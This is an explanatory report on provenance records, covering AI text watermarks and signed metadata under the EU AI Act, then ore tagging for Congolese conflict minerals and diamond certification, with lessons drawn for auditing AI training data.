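*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector found the company's textGrain watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Later editing can weaken any of these marks.

Those results assume a false-positive rate of 1 percent, roughly a hundred times the rate of the best detectors that use no mark, at least on long prose. A provider can set a stricter threshold, but it will then miss more marked text.

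The advertised false-positive rate may also be wrong. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that many guarantees hold only on average over all possible keys, whereas a provider picks one key and uses it on everything. If 90 percent of keys never flag human writing and the rest flag a tenth of it, the average rate is 1 percent, but a provider with one of the bad keys has a rate of 10 percent. Other detectors set their threshold using a sample of unmarked text, and that threshold can fail on text unlike the sample. On Python code, every SynthID key that Dao and colleagues tried missed the 1 percent target, and the highest rates in their tests exceeded 40 percent.

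They had to reconstruct OpenAI's detector from its technical report and infer which SynthID detector Google uses, so the deployed systems may behave differently. Their remedy for watermarks of the first kind is to require stronger evidence before flagging anything. This misses some watermarked content, and it doesn't work for detectors whose threshold comes from a sample, as SynthID's appears to.

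Watermarks are therefore weak in many of the same places as stylistic detectors: short passages, code, and human text that a model has lightly edited. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models and detected the mark in code at a rate near chance. Watermarks have an advantage with new models, because the key works from the first day and nobody has to retrain a detector. A watermark also ties a text to one company, which stylistic detectors do badly for all but the largest developers.

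### Signed notes attached to files

Images, recordings and documents can carry a written record as well. The common standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. A C2PA record is stored in the file's metadata, the information kept alongside the content, and can list the tool that made the file, the date, and later edits. The company that issues the record signs it with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Camera makers use the same standard, so a photographer can also show that a picture came from a camera.

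A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark score because it doesn't depend on a statistical threshold. But the signed label is stored separately from the pixels, so a screenshot, which copies only the pixels into a new file, loses it. OpenAI says that uploading an image, changing its format or resizing it can also remove the label. People do most of these things every day without meaning to hide anything. A watermark in the pixels survives some of these changes, so OpenAI puts both on its images.

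### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Systems already on the market had until December 2. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", so the legal standard depends partly on the quality of the technology.

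Bontcheva, Bechmann and four other independent experts led the drafting of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). It calls for both signed metadata and a watermark on images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short text needs no watermark. Providers must offer a free detector, and by February 2, 2027 they must have a way for their watermark detectors to work together.

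The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to convince national authorities that its own methods are adequate. The European Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Fewer companies than that will mark content, because the Code has a separate part for organisations that merely publish AI content. By the Commission's count of November 18, only 103 of 266 signatories had signed the part for providers.

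California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported in August that the act requires AI providers with at least a million monthly users to offer a public detector.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic puts a version of SynthID-Text into everything its newer Claude models write, and users can't switch it off. It marks text worldwide because it has no durable way of limiting the mark to one region. OpenAI marks ChatGPT text by default only in the EU. Raschka asked why Anthropic didn't mark text only for EU users, and someone answered that the company can't know in advance where Claude's text will end up. Raschka still considers the regulation very strict, and compares it to stopping a drug company from selling in America because someone might export the drug to Europe.

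Anthropic acknowledges that a detected mark indicates only that Claude was probably involved at some point, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. The detector also can't recognise text from another company's model, which would use a different key.

The mark attaches to words that Claude chose, regardless of whose ideas they express. If someone writes an essay in French and asks Claude to translate it, the English version is marked throughout. If a student gets every idea from Claude and writes them up unaided, the essay has no mark. A text that Claude only proofread may have too few changes for a detector to find the mark. A teacher who uses a detector to judge who did the thinking could therefore wrongly credit either Claude or the student, even if the detector works perfectly.

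### Who can read the marks

Most readers can't check a suspicious text for a watermark. Anthropic limits its detector to a private preview for groups such as regulators, newsrooms, researchers and educational organisations, and for businesses that must check their own output, according to its support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI gives only approved researchers and expert organisations access to its text detector. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule*, published by EUobserver on December 2, Byrne (2026) reported that large companies were struggling to let people check texts. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal started the family of methods that Claude's watermark belongs to, told Byrne he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" at the lack of effective public detectors.

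The companies may still be following the rules. The Code lets them restrict text detectors to verified experts until the technology improves, because unreliable results could mislead the public. This precaution is reasonable given the error rates that Dao and colleagues found. But it means the law has so far given investigators a tool for detecting AI text and done little for ordinary readers.

The Code gives no such exemption for images, but public tools for detecting AI-generated images were patchy too. In August, Indicator and the human-rights group WITNESS examined thirteen large providers and ran 243 tests. Seven providers appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image its own generator had made. The tests took place within weeks of the laws taking effect. California's law already applied, but the EU's grace period for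 older systems had months left.

### Stigma, quality and privacy

Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that a watermark shows only that someone used AI, not how they used it, and that people hostile to AI will use it against writers who had a model edit or review their own work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press officer who drafts a release and has Claude tidy or translate it.

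Anthropic's account answers part of this, since light proofreading leaves little to detect. The objection still holds for translation and heavy editing, which people writing in a second language are especially likely to rely on. The law itself attaches little stigma to AI use. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the duty to disclose AI text generally covers only publications that inform the public on certain matters of public interest, and doesn't apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and taken responsibility for it. In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Stan (2026) points out that a proofread email may therefore carry a mark that the Act doesn't require, while a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label.

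Users also complained that watermarks make the writing worse. In the two models Nemecek and colleagues tested, watermarking affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. On code, one model lost three points of correctness and the other showed no measurable loss. These results are for the published method, and nobody outside the companies can compare marked and unmarked output from Claude or Gemini.

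Anthropic maintains that nothing in its watermark or key identifies a user. But a company that gave each customer a different key could trace a text to a customer by seeing which key matched, without adding anything to the text. No outside test could distinguish this from a single shared key. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that only an independent audit of the company's key management could resolve the question. Watermarking would then depend, as input control does, on a trustworthy record of what the producer did.

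### When a missing mark is evidence

A text without a watermark is suspicious, or reassuring, only to the extent that other texts have watermarks. Similarly, a medicine without a serial number is suspicious where every lawful package must have one. The table assumes that an editor receives equal numbers of human and AI texts and can check them against the key of every producer that uses watermarks. It also assumes that the check catches 95 percent of marked texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked ones.

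| Share of AI texts from producers that mark | Chance that a text with no detected mark is AI-written |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 48 percent |
| 50 percent | 34 percent |
| 90 percent | 13 percent |
| 100 percent | 5 percent |

In the top row, a clean result barely changes the chance from the 50 percent it was before any check. That row roughly describes someone who could check only for Claude. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* cites a survey from the second quarter of 2026 in which about 10 percent of consumers used Claude and 50 percent used ChatGPT, which had no text watermark at the time.

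If the editor is worried about deception, even the lower rows overstate how well the check works. The relevant figure is the share of marked text among people who want to hide their use of AI, and those people can choose a model that doesn't mark its output.

Open-weight models make that choice easy, because SynthID-Text and the green list both work as each word is drawn, and anyone running a downloaded model controls that step. Defenders of marking can fairly reply that most people use hosted services and don't try to hide it, so marks would still identify a great deal of ordinary AI text. They can also point to GaussMark, one of the schemes that Dao and colleagues tested, which adds a keyed pattern of small random changes to the model's parameters, so the mark comes with the download. The Code encourages model developers to build marks into the parameters but doesn't require it. The Commission's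 November list of signatories did not include Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, the open-weight model that detectors mistook for Claude.

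## Conflict minerals: tagging ore to certify its origin

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo raise part of their money from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. They tax miners, charge traders at roadblocks and sometimes control the mines outright. Since about 2010, governments and manufacturers have tried to cut off this income by recording where ore comes from. Their experience tests whether a record of a product's inputs can show what inspecting the product cannot.

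Such a scheme can fail in two ways. The records may be false, which counts directly against the premise. Or the records may be accurate but the fighting continues because armed groups find other money. That counts against a separate premise, that the input determines the outcome. Most evaluations measure violence, so they can't easily tell these failures apart.

### From the mine to the phone

Much of the region's ore comes from artisanal mines, where people dig with hand tools. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report from the office that audits federal programmes for the US Congress, describes the tracing of tin, tantalum and tungsten, which the trade calls the 3T metals. In simplified form, it works like this:

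1. Inspectors visit a mine and grade it. A green mine meets every standard, including no conflict and no child labour. A yellow mine has six months to fix its problems, and a red mine can't sell ore for certified export.
2. At an approved mine, an agent puts the ore in a bag and attaches a numbered tag.
3. Traders take the bags to an exporter, which sells the ore to a smelter, often through another trading company.
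4. The smelter extracts the metal, which goes into components such as the tantalum capacitors on a phone's circuit board.
5. The phone company asks its suppliers which smelters they use, and compares the answers with a list of smelters that have passed an audit.

The record is incomplete from the first step, mine inspection. A Congolese official told GAO that inspectors visited only about two-thirds of the country's artisanal sites between 2017 and 2021, although a mine rated green needs a new certificate every year.

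Smelters matter most because there are few of them and because smelting removes evidence of an ore's origin. Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, explain that melting and refining remove the mineral and chemical traits that could reveal it. Nobody can test a capacitor to find out which mine its tantalum came from. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body, therefore audits how smelters choose and check their suppliers, and publishes the names of those that pass.

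### What companies have to disclose

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, an American financial-reform law of 2010, put legal pressure on the companies at the end of the supply chain. Under it, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted a disclosure rule in 2012. Companies that report to the SEC and need any of the four metals for their products must make a reasonable inquiry into whether the metal came from Congo or the nine countries around it. If it may have come from there, they must investigate its source and chain of custody and report what they find. The first reports were due in 2014. Congress relied on publicity instead of forbidding companies to buy from armed groups.

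The rule originally required companies to identify products they had not found to be "DRC conflict free", but a federal appeals court held in 2014 that this requirement violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff then advised that a company needed an independent audit only if it chose to call a product conflict-free. Of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023, seven submitted an audit.

GAO read a random sample of 100 of those filings. Among companies that investigated the source of their minerals, an estimated 62 percent couldn't determine whether the minerals came from the region. Nobody knows what share bought from armed groups. Only 15 percent said they could tell whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of them said the minerals had not.

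Part of the trouble is that even an accurate tag on a bag of ore is no use to a manufacturer that can't find out which bags went into its metal. A manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers in many tiers. Some don't answer its survey, and others list the smelters for everything they sell, not just for the parts it bought. Smelters also treat their sources as a trade secret, so some audit programmes give manufacturers only a combined list of the countries that all their smelters buy from.

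The European Union's regulation, in force since January 2021, puts the duty on importers of the metals, who are closer to the smelters. It also covers conflict areas outside central Africa. But it relies on some of the same checks, because importers can meet their obligations through RMI's audit programme, which the EU recognised in 2025.

### Two studies with opposite results

GAO found no evidence that the American rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and it found more violence around gold mines. Before the law, violent events occurred in about 14 percent of months in districts that had gold mines and were likely to be most affected. GAO associates the rule with a 69 percent increase in districts with an average number of gold mines, which would raise the figure to about 24 percent.

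Baik and colleagues found that the average share of certified conflict-free smelters in companies' supply chains rose from 44.6 percent in 2014 to 81.9 percent in 2018. They also found that, after the first filings, conflicts in the mining areas of the ten covered countries fell by about 35 percent relative to other areas.

The smelter figures need some care because fewer than half of the companies published a list of smelters, and the average covers only 147 companies in 2014 and 316 in 2018. The share can also rise without any company changing its suppliers, because more smelters pass the audit. In 2014, 64 of 201 smelters had certificates, and in 2018, 174 of 289 did. About 23 more companies named a smelter once it had its certificate, which is some evidence of real demand for certified metal. Even so, a certified smelter's ore may still have come from an armed group, because the certificate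 is evidence about the smelter's procedures.

The two studies of violence differ in almost every part of their design.

| | GAO | Baik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing line | July 2010, when the law passed | 2014, when companies first filed |
| Years covered | 2004 to 2022 | 2010 to 2019 |
| Areas compared | More and less affected districts of eastern Congo | Mining and non-mining areas, in the covered countries and the rest of Africa |
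| Mines | Artisanal | Industrial |
| Main outcome | Any violent event in a district in a month | Conflicts in a 55-kilometre square in a year |

The date chosen to separate "before" from "after" could alone determine whether violence appears to have risen or fallen. After the law passed, Congo's president suspended artisanal mining in the east for six months, and large electronics companies stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their ore was clean. Suppose a district had 10 violent events a year before 2010, 20 a year during this upheaval, and 13 a year once tagging had spread. Comparing the years from 2014 on with the upheaval would show a 35 percent fall in violence, while comparing all the years since 2010 with those before would show a rise.

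These numbers are invented, but the early damage is plausible. A 2023 study by Jeffrey Bloem, which GAO cites, found that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in Congo through 2016. The number of workers at the 3T mines in his data fell by 42 to 51 percent, and Bloem suggests that men who lost mining work had more reason to join an armed group.

The 35 percent figure comes from industrial mines, where tagging was least needed because they usually have strong security and armed groups interfere with them less than with artisanal mines. The estimate is also sensitive to method, and *The Real Effects of Conflict Minerals Disclosures*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an earlier version of the same research, put the fall at roughly 15 percent.

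### What the SEC objected to

The SEC complained that GAO had blamed the SEC's rule for the effects of the whole law, inferred causes from weak statistics and left out studies with contrary findings. It also said that other events, including the mining ban and a surge in fighting from 2017, could explain the violence, and that the conflict data had gaps.

In response, GAO replaced causal language with talk of "association" and added a test that stopped at the end of 2016. The link between gold mines and violence remained. GAO had set aside the 35 percent result because the study had no data from before the law and didn't separate Congo from its neighbours. GAO replied that the ban and the boycotts were responses to the law and therefore part of its effect.

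The study evaluates everything that followed the law, including a boycott the law didn't require. That is a fair way to judge a law, but it is weak evidence about whether numbered tags, once in use, keep an armed group's ore out of the supply chain.

### Gold and the other metals

The studies agree more when they separate the metals. Baik and colleagues found that conflict in eastern Congo fell after 2014 in districts with many 3T mines, and found weak evidence that it rose in districts with many gold mines. GAO's main analysis found no effect around 3T mines, although one variant showed less violence in affected districts with the fewest 3T mines and in those with the most.

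Gold is easier than the tagged metals to carry, melt and separate from the rock that might identify it. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the American rule doesn't cover. Several researchers therefore think armed groups moved from metals that buyers could trace to gold, which they couldn't. If so, tagging put some pressure on them, since they would otherwise have had no reason to move.

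Between 2021 and 2023, the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, visited 829 mines. It found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 55 percent of gold sites and 35 percent of 3T sites, which tagging was designed for. Tagging may well have helped. In a 2020 survey, households near tagged mines reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers, though they didn't feel safer.

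Even perfect records of the ore's origin might not have brought peace, because armed groups also tax crops, run roadblocks and kidnap people for ransom. The experts GAO interviewed didn't expect a disclosure rule alone to reduce violence much. A better test of the records themselves is to follow ore from a mine that everyone agrees an armed group controls.

### Coltan from Rubaya

The coltan mines around Rubaya, in Congo's North Kivu province, supply about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. M23, a rebel group that Rwanda's army supports, had captured the mines by April 2024. The main tagging programme, ITSCI, which the tin and tantalum industries oversee, had already stopped tagging there in December 2023. Any ITSCI tag on ore mined at Rubaya since then is false.

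United Nations experts estimate that more than 120 tonnes of this coltan a month entered Rwanda between May and October 2024, and that M23 collected about $800,000 a month by taxing production and trade. Seven companies shipped almost 85 percent of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025. *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (Global Witness, 2026), based on a year-long investigation, concludes that at least five of them bought from Rubaya.

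Much of the evidence comes from unnamed traders and smugglers, whose accounts outsiders can't check. Customs records support the claims about who sold to whom, but not those about which mine the ore came from. Several buyers and smelters deny handling conflict coltan, and most Rwandan exporters didn't reply. Still, the traders' accounts agree on how the tagging fails, and some official figures are hard to explain without smuggling.

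### Tags attached after the fact

Four traders told Global Witness that exporters in the ITSCI programme bought their smuggled Rubaya coltan and that it received ITSCI tags. One described a company in Kigali, Rwanda, tagging ore from Congo, which then "becomes Rwandan coltan". In at least two cases, the buyers attached the tags themselves, although this is the job of Rwanda's mining authority. Another smuggler said he could phone the authority and get as many tags as he needed.

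The tags in these accounts were genuine and their numbers would match the database, but people lied about when and where they had attached them. A tag is evidence of origin only if an honest person ties it on at the mine, so the scheme depends on the honesty of whoever holds the unused tags. A training log that an AI developer fills in after the run would have the same weakness, even if it were stored securely.

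In this scheme, the record is only loosely tied to the ore. Putting the records on a blockchain, a shared database that is very hard to alter, wouldn't help, because it would also preserve a first entry that was false.

### More ore than the mines could produce

Quantities are harder to fake than tags, and ITSCI relied on them in its response to the UN experts' report of June 2026. It recorded exports of 6,646 tonnes of 3T minerals from Rwanda in 2025, half of the 13,295 tonnes in the central bank's figures. ITSCI's total had fallen by 11 percent while the national total had risen by 33 percent. ITSCI concludes that the increase came through channels it doesn't monitor.

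This answer is good for tin, which accounts for most of the increase, but weaker for coltan. ITSCI's statement doesn't give a tonnage for coltan, but its other figures imply that ITSCI covered about 2,100 of roughly 2,600 tonnes in 2025. Global Witness calculates that in 2024, the year M23 took the mines, tagged coltan made up almost all of Rwanda's coltan exports and grew by nearly as much as the total. A stable total can also hide smuggling if Congolese ore replaces Rwandan ore in the tagged bags.

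ITSCI also doubts the UN estimate of 120 tonnes a month. At that rate, 960 tonnes would have crossed the border between May and December 2024, but tagged exports grew by only about 300 tonnes that year. There are at least two possible explanations for the other 660 tonnes. Smuggling was already high in 2023, so some of the new ore may have replaced ore smuggled earlier. Some may also have left Rwanda untagged, since other countries recorded importing more Rwandan coltan than Rwanda recorded exporting. It is still unclear from these explanations how much of the 960 tonnes was tagged.

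The gap is larger by Rwanda's own figures. The government has put annual 3T production at 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes, at least 4,000 tonnes below the country's 2025 exports. Part of the difference could be legitimate if mines have expanded since that estimate or if the country's tin smelter legally imports ore. But the UN experts think even the production figure is too high, because it conflicts with geological studies and with data from Rwanda's statistics office.

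An auditor could resolve much of this with production figures for each mine, checked on site. Rwanda doesn't publish them, and ITSCI refused to give Global Witness its own, citing confidentiality. Each smelter's auditor sees only what that smelter bought. Suppose a mine can produce 60 tonnes a year and sells 50 tonnes, on paper, to each of three smelters. Each auditor sees a plausible 50 tonnes, and none of them can tell that the mine's total sales exceed what it can produce.

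### Moving to another certifier

By mid-2026, ITSCI had suspended six exporters in Rwanda for failing to show that they were checking their supplies. But a suspended exporter can turn to a rival scheme called Better Mining.

ITSCI suspended the exporter Philbert Trading Minerals in November 2025, and Philbert began working with Better Mining the same month. Two smugglers told Global Witness that they regularly sold Philbert coltan from Rubaya. Another exporter, Sunrise Metal Company, stopped shipping after ITSCI suspended it in April 2025. A new company at the same address then began selling to three of Sunrise's former customers, and it too joined Better Mining that month.

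Better Mining denies tagging any conflict ore and says Global Witness has produced no evidence of such ore entering its system. It also says it hasn't decided whether to admit Sunrise itself. Philbert, Sunrise and the new company did not reply to Global Witness.

ITSCI had a near-monopoly for years, and a stricter rival could have raised standards. But exporters choose which scheme to join, so a certifier that expels them may only lose their business to a more lenient one. The public can't easily tell whether this is happening because Better Mining, unlike ITSCI, doesn't publish its members or the incidents it finds.

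A further problem arises when a mine belongs to two schemes, because each scheme covers only some of the mine's sales. ITSCI stopped giving tags to several mining companies in 2025 after they decided to use more than one service, and resumed only once they had agreed on controls. If an AI rule lets developers choose among private auditors, the obvious precaution is to make one auditor's suspension of a developer binding on the others.

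The industry mostly appoints its own checker. A trading company and two smelters played a key part in creating ITSCI, and all eight main smelters that process Rwandan coltan are members.

### A chokepoint in another country

Those eight smelters are the chokepoint the scheme was built around. An inspectorate could visit all of them in a month. Yet all eight passed RMI's audits in 2024 and 2025, even though Global Witness says at least four had probably processed coltan connected to the war. Two told their auditors they didn't buy from high-risk areas, although trade records show they bought from Rwanda.

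RMI replies that ore can spend more than a year in a warehouse, so auditors may not yet have checked the shipments in question. That could explain why some smelters passed. It also means a smelter can keep its certificate for a year or more after it starts buying from a new war zone.

The smelters that answered Global Witness deny buying conflict ore, and several cite their due diligence. Samsung said it had no concerns about its dealings with one of them, and cited the smelter's audit. Auditors may rely on the tagging schemes. Companies and auditors can therefore all act in good faith without adding any evidence beyond the tag.

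Having few smelters makes inspection cheap, but a government still needs the authority to enter them. Six of the smelters are in China, one is in Kazakhstan and one is in Thailand. The SEC's rule binds manufacturers several steps further down the chain, and Washington and Brussels have mostly had to rely on customers to put pressure on the smelters. Some smelters have left the audit programmes, and some argue that they needn't take part because many of their customers aren't subject to the American rule.

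### The test that Rwanda reportedly refused

Until ore reaches the smelter, its chemistry can reveal where it came from. German researchers spent millions of dollars developing an "analytical fingerprint", which compares a sample's composition with that of ore from known mines. An inspector could use it to back up the paperwork by testing ore from a tagged bag against the origin claimed on the tag.

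According to Global Witness, nobody has used the tool for this purpose, because Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply it and has questioned its reliability. The claim that Rwanda refused comes from one unnamed expert involved in the matter. Rwanda's mining authority did not respond to Global Witness's request for comment.

Even the cheaper test that laboratories routinely use to measure the grade of coltan before export can raise suspicion. Global Witness saw one result of more than 41 percent tantalum, well above what is typical of Rwandan ore. The accused companies also cite chemistry in their defence. Traxys, a Luxembourg trading company that bought from three of the exporters, says the minerals it received differed from Congolese ore. Halcyon, a trader in the United Arab Emirates, cites a similar fingerprint for ore it bought in North Kivu in 2023. Both sides apparently expect sceptics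 to trust chemical evidence more than tags.

Smugglers often mix Congolese coltan with Rwandan, which makes the fingerprint harder to interpret, and once the ore has been smelted there is no fingerprint left to compare. Training has a similar effect on data. An inspector can check a training set for a pirated book much as a chemist can test a bag of ore, but only before the developer deletes the files. The inspector therefore needs timely access, and a legal right to it without the developer's consent.

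## Diamonds: certificates, tracing and laboratory-grown stones

Diamonds pose much the same problem as coltan, except that governments issue the certificates. A buyer may want to know whether a stone's sale funded a war, which country it came from, or whether it was mined or grown in a laboratory. The trade has a different system for answering each question, and some work much better than others.

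### A certificate for every shipment

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone sold rough (uncut) diamonds to pay for their wars. IMPACT's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015) puts the deaths from such conflicts in Africa in the hundreds of thousands. Governments, diamond companies and campaigners responded by negotiating the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme that took effect in 2003. Each participant writes the rules into its own law, as the scheme isn't a treaty. The 60 participants represent 86 countries because the European Union counts as one participant.

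The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002) sets out what happens to a shipment that leaves or enters the EU:

1. The exporter brings the stones to a government office with evidence that they entered the EU lawfully.
2. The office issues a numbered certificate and has the stones sealed in a tamper-resistant container.
3. On import, an official checks the certificate and the seal. The office may open every container or only those that a risk analysis picks out.
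4. If something is wrong, the office detains the shipment.

Participants may trade rough diamonds only with each other. Otherwise a rebel group could sell to a dealer outside the scheme, who could resell the stones to participants. The rule also makes expulsion a serious penalty, since an expelled country loses nearly all its lawful customers. The scheme removed the Republic of Congo in 2004 because the country was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for. Reviewers could rely on that discrepancy without identifying any smuggled stones.

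### Mixed parcels and cut stones

A certificate describes the contents of a container, so it can be matched to a particular stone only until someone opens the container. Dealers then sort the diamonds by size, colour and quality. Suppose a dealer imports 100 carats (20 grams) each from Botswana, Angola and Russia, sorts them together, and exports the best 150 carats. Under EU law, the exported parcel is a "parcel of mixed origin". Nobody can say how much of it came from each country, but because every stone arrived with a valid certificate, it still meets the chain-of-custody model called segregation, which allows certified material to be mixed only with other certified material.

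Before a dealer can export that parcel, an official needs "conclusive evidence" that the stones entered the EU lawfully. If the dealer belongs to an approved trade association, a signed declaration is enough. The association must have its members' records audited and expel serious offenders, which gives the declaration some backing, but the official is still relying on the dealer's word.

Polished diamonds don't need a certificate. They are covered only by the industry's System of Warranties, under which sellers promise on every invoice that the stones are conflict free. According to the Kimberley Process' *Find answers to the big challenges we face*, sellers may base this promise on their own knowledge or on their supplier's written guarantee. A jeweller at the end of a long chain of sales can therefore make the promise in good faith even if the first seller lied.

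### What counts as a conflict diamond

The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance armed conflict against legitimate governments. The definition doesn't cover violence by a government's own forces, so an official can truthfully certify a diamond as conflict-free even if soldiers killed people to get it.

In late 2008 Zimbabwe's army drove thousands of informal miners out of the Marange diamond fields in the east of the country, and Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers killed more than 200 people. The Kimberley Process restricted exports from Marange in 2009, but it had to base the restrictions on smuggling and weak controls at the site, because killings by a government's army didn't make the stones conflict diamonds. It let exports resume in November 2011. Global Witness, which had helped create the scheme, left the next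 month and cited Zimbabwe as one of its reasons.

The definition came closer to covering the Central African Republic. A rebel coalition seized power there in March 2013, and the scheme suspended the country that May. It later allowed exports from some approved zones, and its plenary readmitted the country in November 2024. United Nations experts estimated that smugglers took out about 140,000 carats in the first year and a half of the suspension. Partnership Africa Canada, a campaign group, reported in 2016 that some diamonds went through Cameroon and received Cameroonian certificates, much as smuggled coltan acquires Rwandan tags.

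Participants have tried repeatedly to widen the definition of a conflict diamond, but every change requires consensus. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* recounts failed attempts in 2019, 2022 and 2025. At the 2025 meeting in Dubai, Western countries wanted to include armed forces that act for a state. Many African producers replied that this would politicise the scheme and undermine their sovereignty. Jaff Bamenjo, coordinator of the scheme's civil-society coalition, told IDEX Online that Russia and its allies also opposed the change. Its *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that another attempt failed in New Delhi on December 4, 2026. Participants there did agree on a budget and a future chair.

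The narrow definition has some advantages. Officials can often establish that rebels hold a mine, whereas a government accused of "systematic violence" will dispute the charge. The narrow wording probably also helped bring nearly every producer into the scheme. But a wider definition would accuse the same governments that issue the certificates, and each of them has a veto.

A certificate for training data could have the same weakness. If it ruled out only pirated books, a developer could obtain one honestly after training on thousands of lawfully bought books whose authors never agreed to that use.

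### Did the scheme end the trade in conflict diamonds?

Supporters of the Kimberley Process often cite the small share of diamonds that still finance rebels. In 2013 South Africa's mining minister said that 99 percent of traded diamonds were conflict free, according to SAnews' *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade* (2013). The Kimberley Process now puts conflict diamonds at less than 0.1 percent of world production, and attributes the figure to its own estimates and the UN's without giving a method. Estimates for the late 1990s ranged from about 4 percent, the industry's figure, to 15 percent.

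Only stones that meet the definition of a conflict diamond count toward such a figure. Suppose rebels control mines that produce 4 percent of the world's diamonds. Even if nobody checked a certificate, the share of conflict diamonds would fall to zero if the rebels signed a peace agreement, or if the army captured the mines and forced villagers to dig at gunpoint.

The certificates probably don't deserve most of the credit, because the wars in Sierra Leone and Angola both ended in 2002, before the scheme took effect, and Liberia's ended in August 2003. Earlier UN embargoes on rebel diamonds may have helped, but the EU's regulation of December 2002 recorded that they had failed to stop the flow.

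Better evidence for the scheme comes from Sierra Leone, where the Kimberley Process says legal exports have grown a hundredfold since the war. A smuggler who needs a certificate to reach the main markets has a reason to sell through legal channels, where the government can tax the sale. Some of the growth must also have come from peace, which let mines reopen and the government regain control of the diamond fields.

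A tiny share of world diamond production can matter a great deal to a small war. The 140,000 carats that smugglers took out of the Central African Republic were roughly 0.07 percent of the world's output over the same period. Even if every stone had financed an armed group, the claim of "less than 0.1 percent" could still have been true.

### Following a single stone

Stone-level tracing attaches the record to the diamond itself. De Beers, the mining company, developed a register called Tracr for this purpose, and other firms offer similar services. The method works roughly like this:

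1. At or near the mine, a scanner records a rough stone's weight, its shape in three dimensions and often its internal flaws. The register gives the stone an identity and records its mine.
2. The cutter plans on a computer which polished gems to cut from the stone, and adds the plan to the record.
3. After cutting, someone scans each gem. The software checks that it would have fitted inside the rough stone, in the planned position and with matching flaws.
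4. A later owner can have the gem measured again and compared with the record.

Suppose a rough stone weighs 2.4 carats and the plan is to cut gems of 0.9 and 0.3 carats from it. If the cutter registers those two and then a third gem of 0.9 carats, the software can detect that the third doesn't fit in what is left. Swapping in another stone of the right size is harder to catch if the scan records only outer shape. Recording internal flaws makes a swap easier to catch, because the substitute would need the same flaws in the same places.

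Scanning the stone is far better than tagging a sack, because the stone itself serves as the identifier. As with ore tags, though, the first entry can be false, and later scans of a smuggled stone would still match it. Tracing also works better for large mines than for people digging with shovels, who rarely have a scanner and may sell to a passing buyer the same day.

### The ban on Russian diamonds

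Russia mines more diamonds than any other country, and under the narrow definition its stones qualify for ordinary Kimberley certificates because they profit a government rather than a rebel group. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Group of Seven (G7) countries therefore imposed their own import bans, which depend on where a stone was mined. The European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025) puts the revenue at stake at about €4 billion a year.

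Since September 2024, the EU's ban has covered Russian diamonds of at least half a carat that were cut in another country. The EU has a chokepoint for rough stones because Belgium handles 99.99 percent of the bloc's rough diamond imports, and those in scope must go through one office in Antwerp. Since March 2025, importers of mixed parcels have also had to present a certificate that names every country where the stones were mined. The office then registers the stones under a 35-digit G7 certificate number.

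Polished stones are harder to trace. More than 90 percent of the world's diamonds go to India for cutting and polishing, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). AWDC, Antwerp's diamond-trade body, notes that polished stones don't get a G7 certificate. The EU had planned to close this gap by making tracing mandatory from January 1, 2026, but the Commission backed away in December 2025 because countries still disagreed about what evidence to accept.

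The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) has required importers since April 24 to sign a "due diligence statement" that their polished diamonds aren't Russian. On May 4, Belgian officials began making random checks before the stones clear customs. Importers may support their statement with invoices, transport papers, certificates for the original rough, or records from a register such as Tracr.

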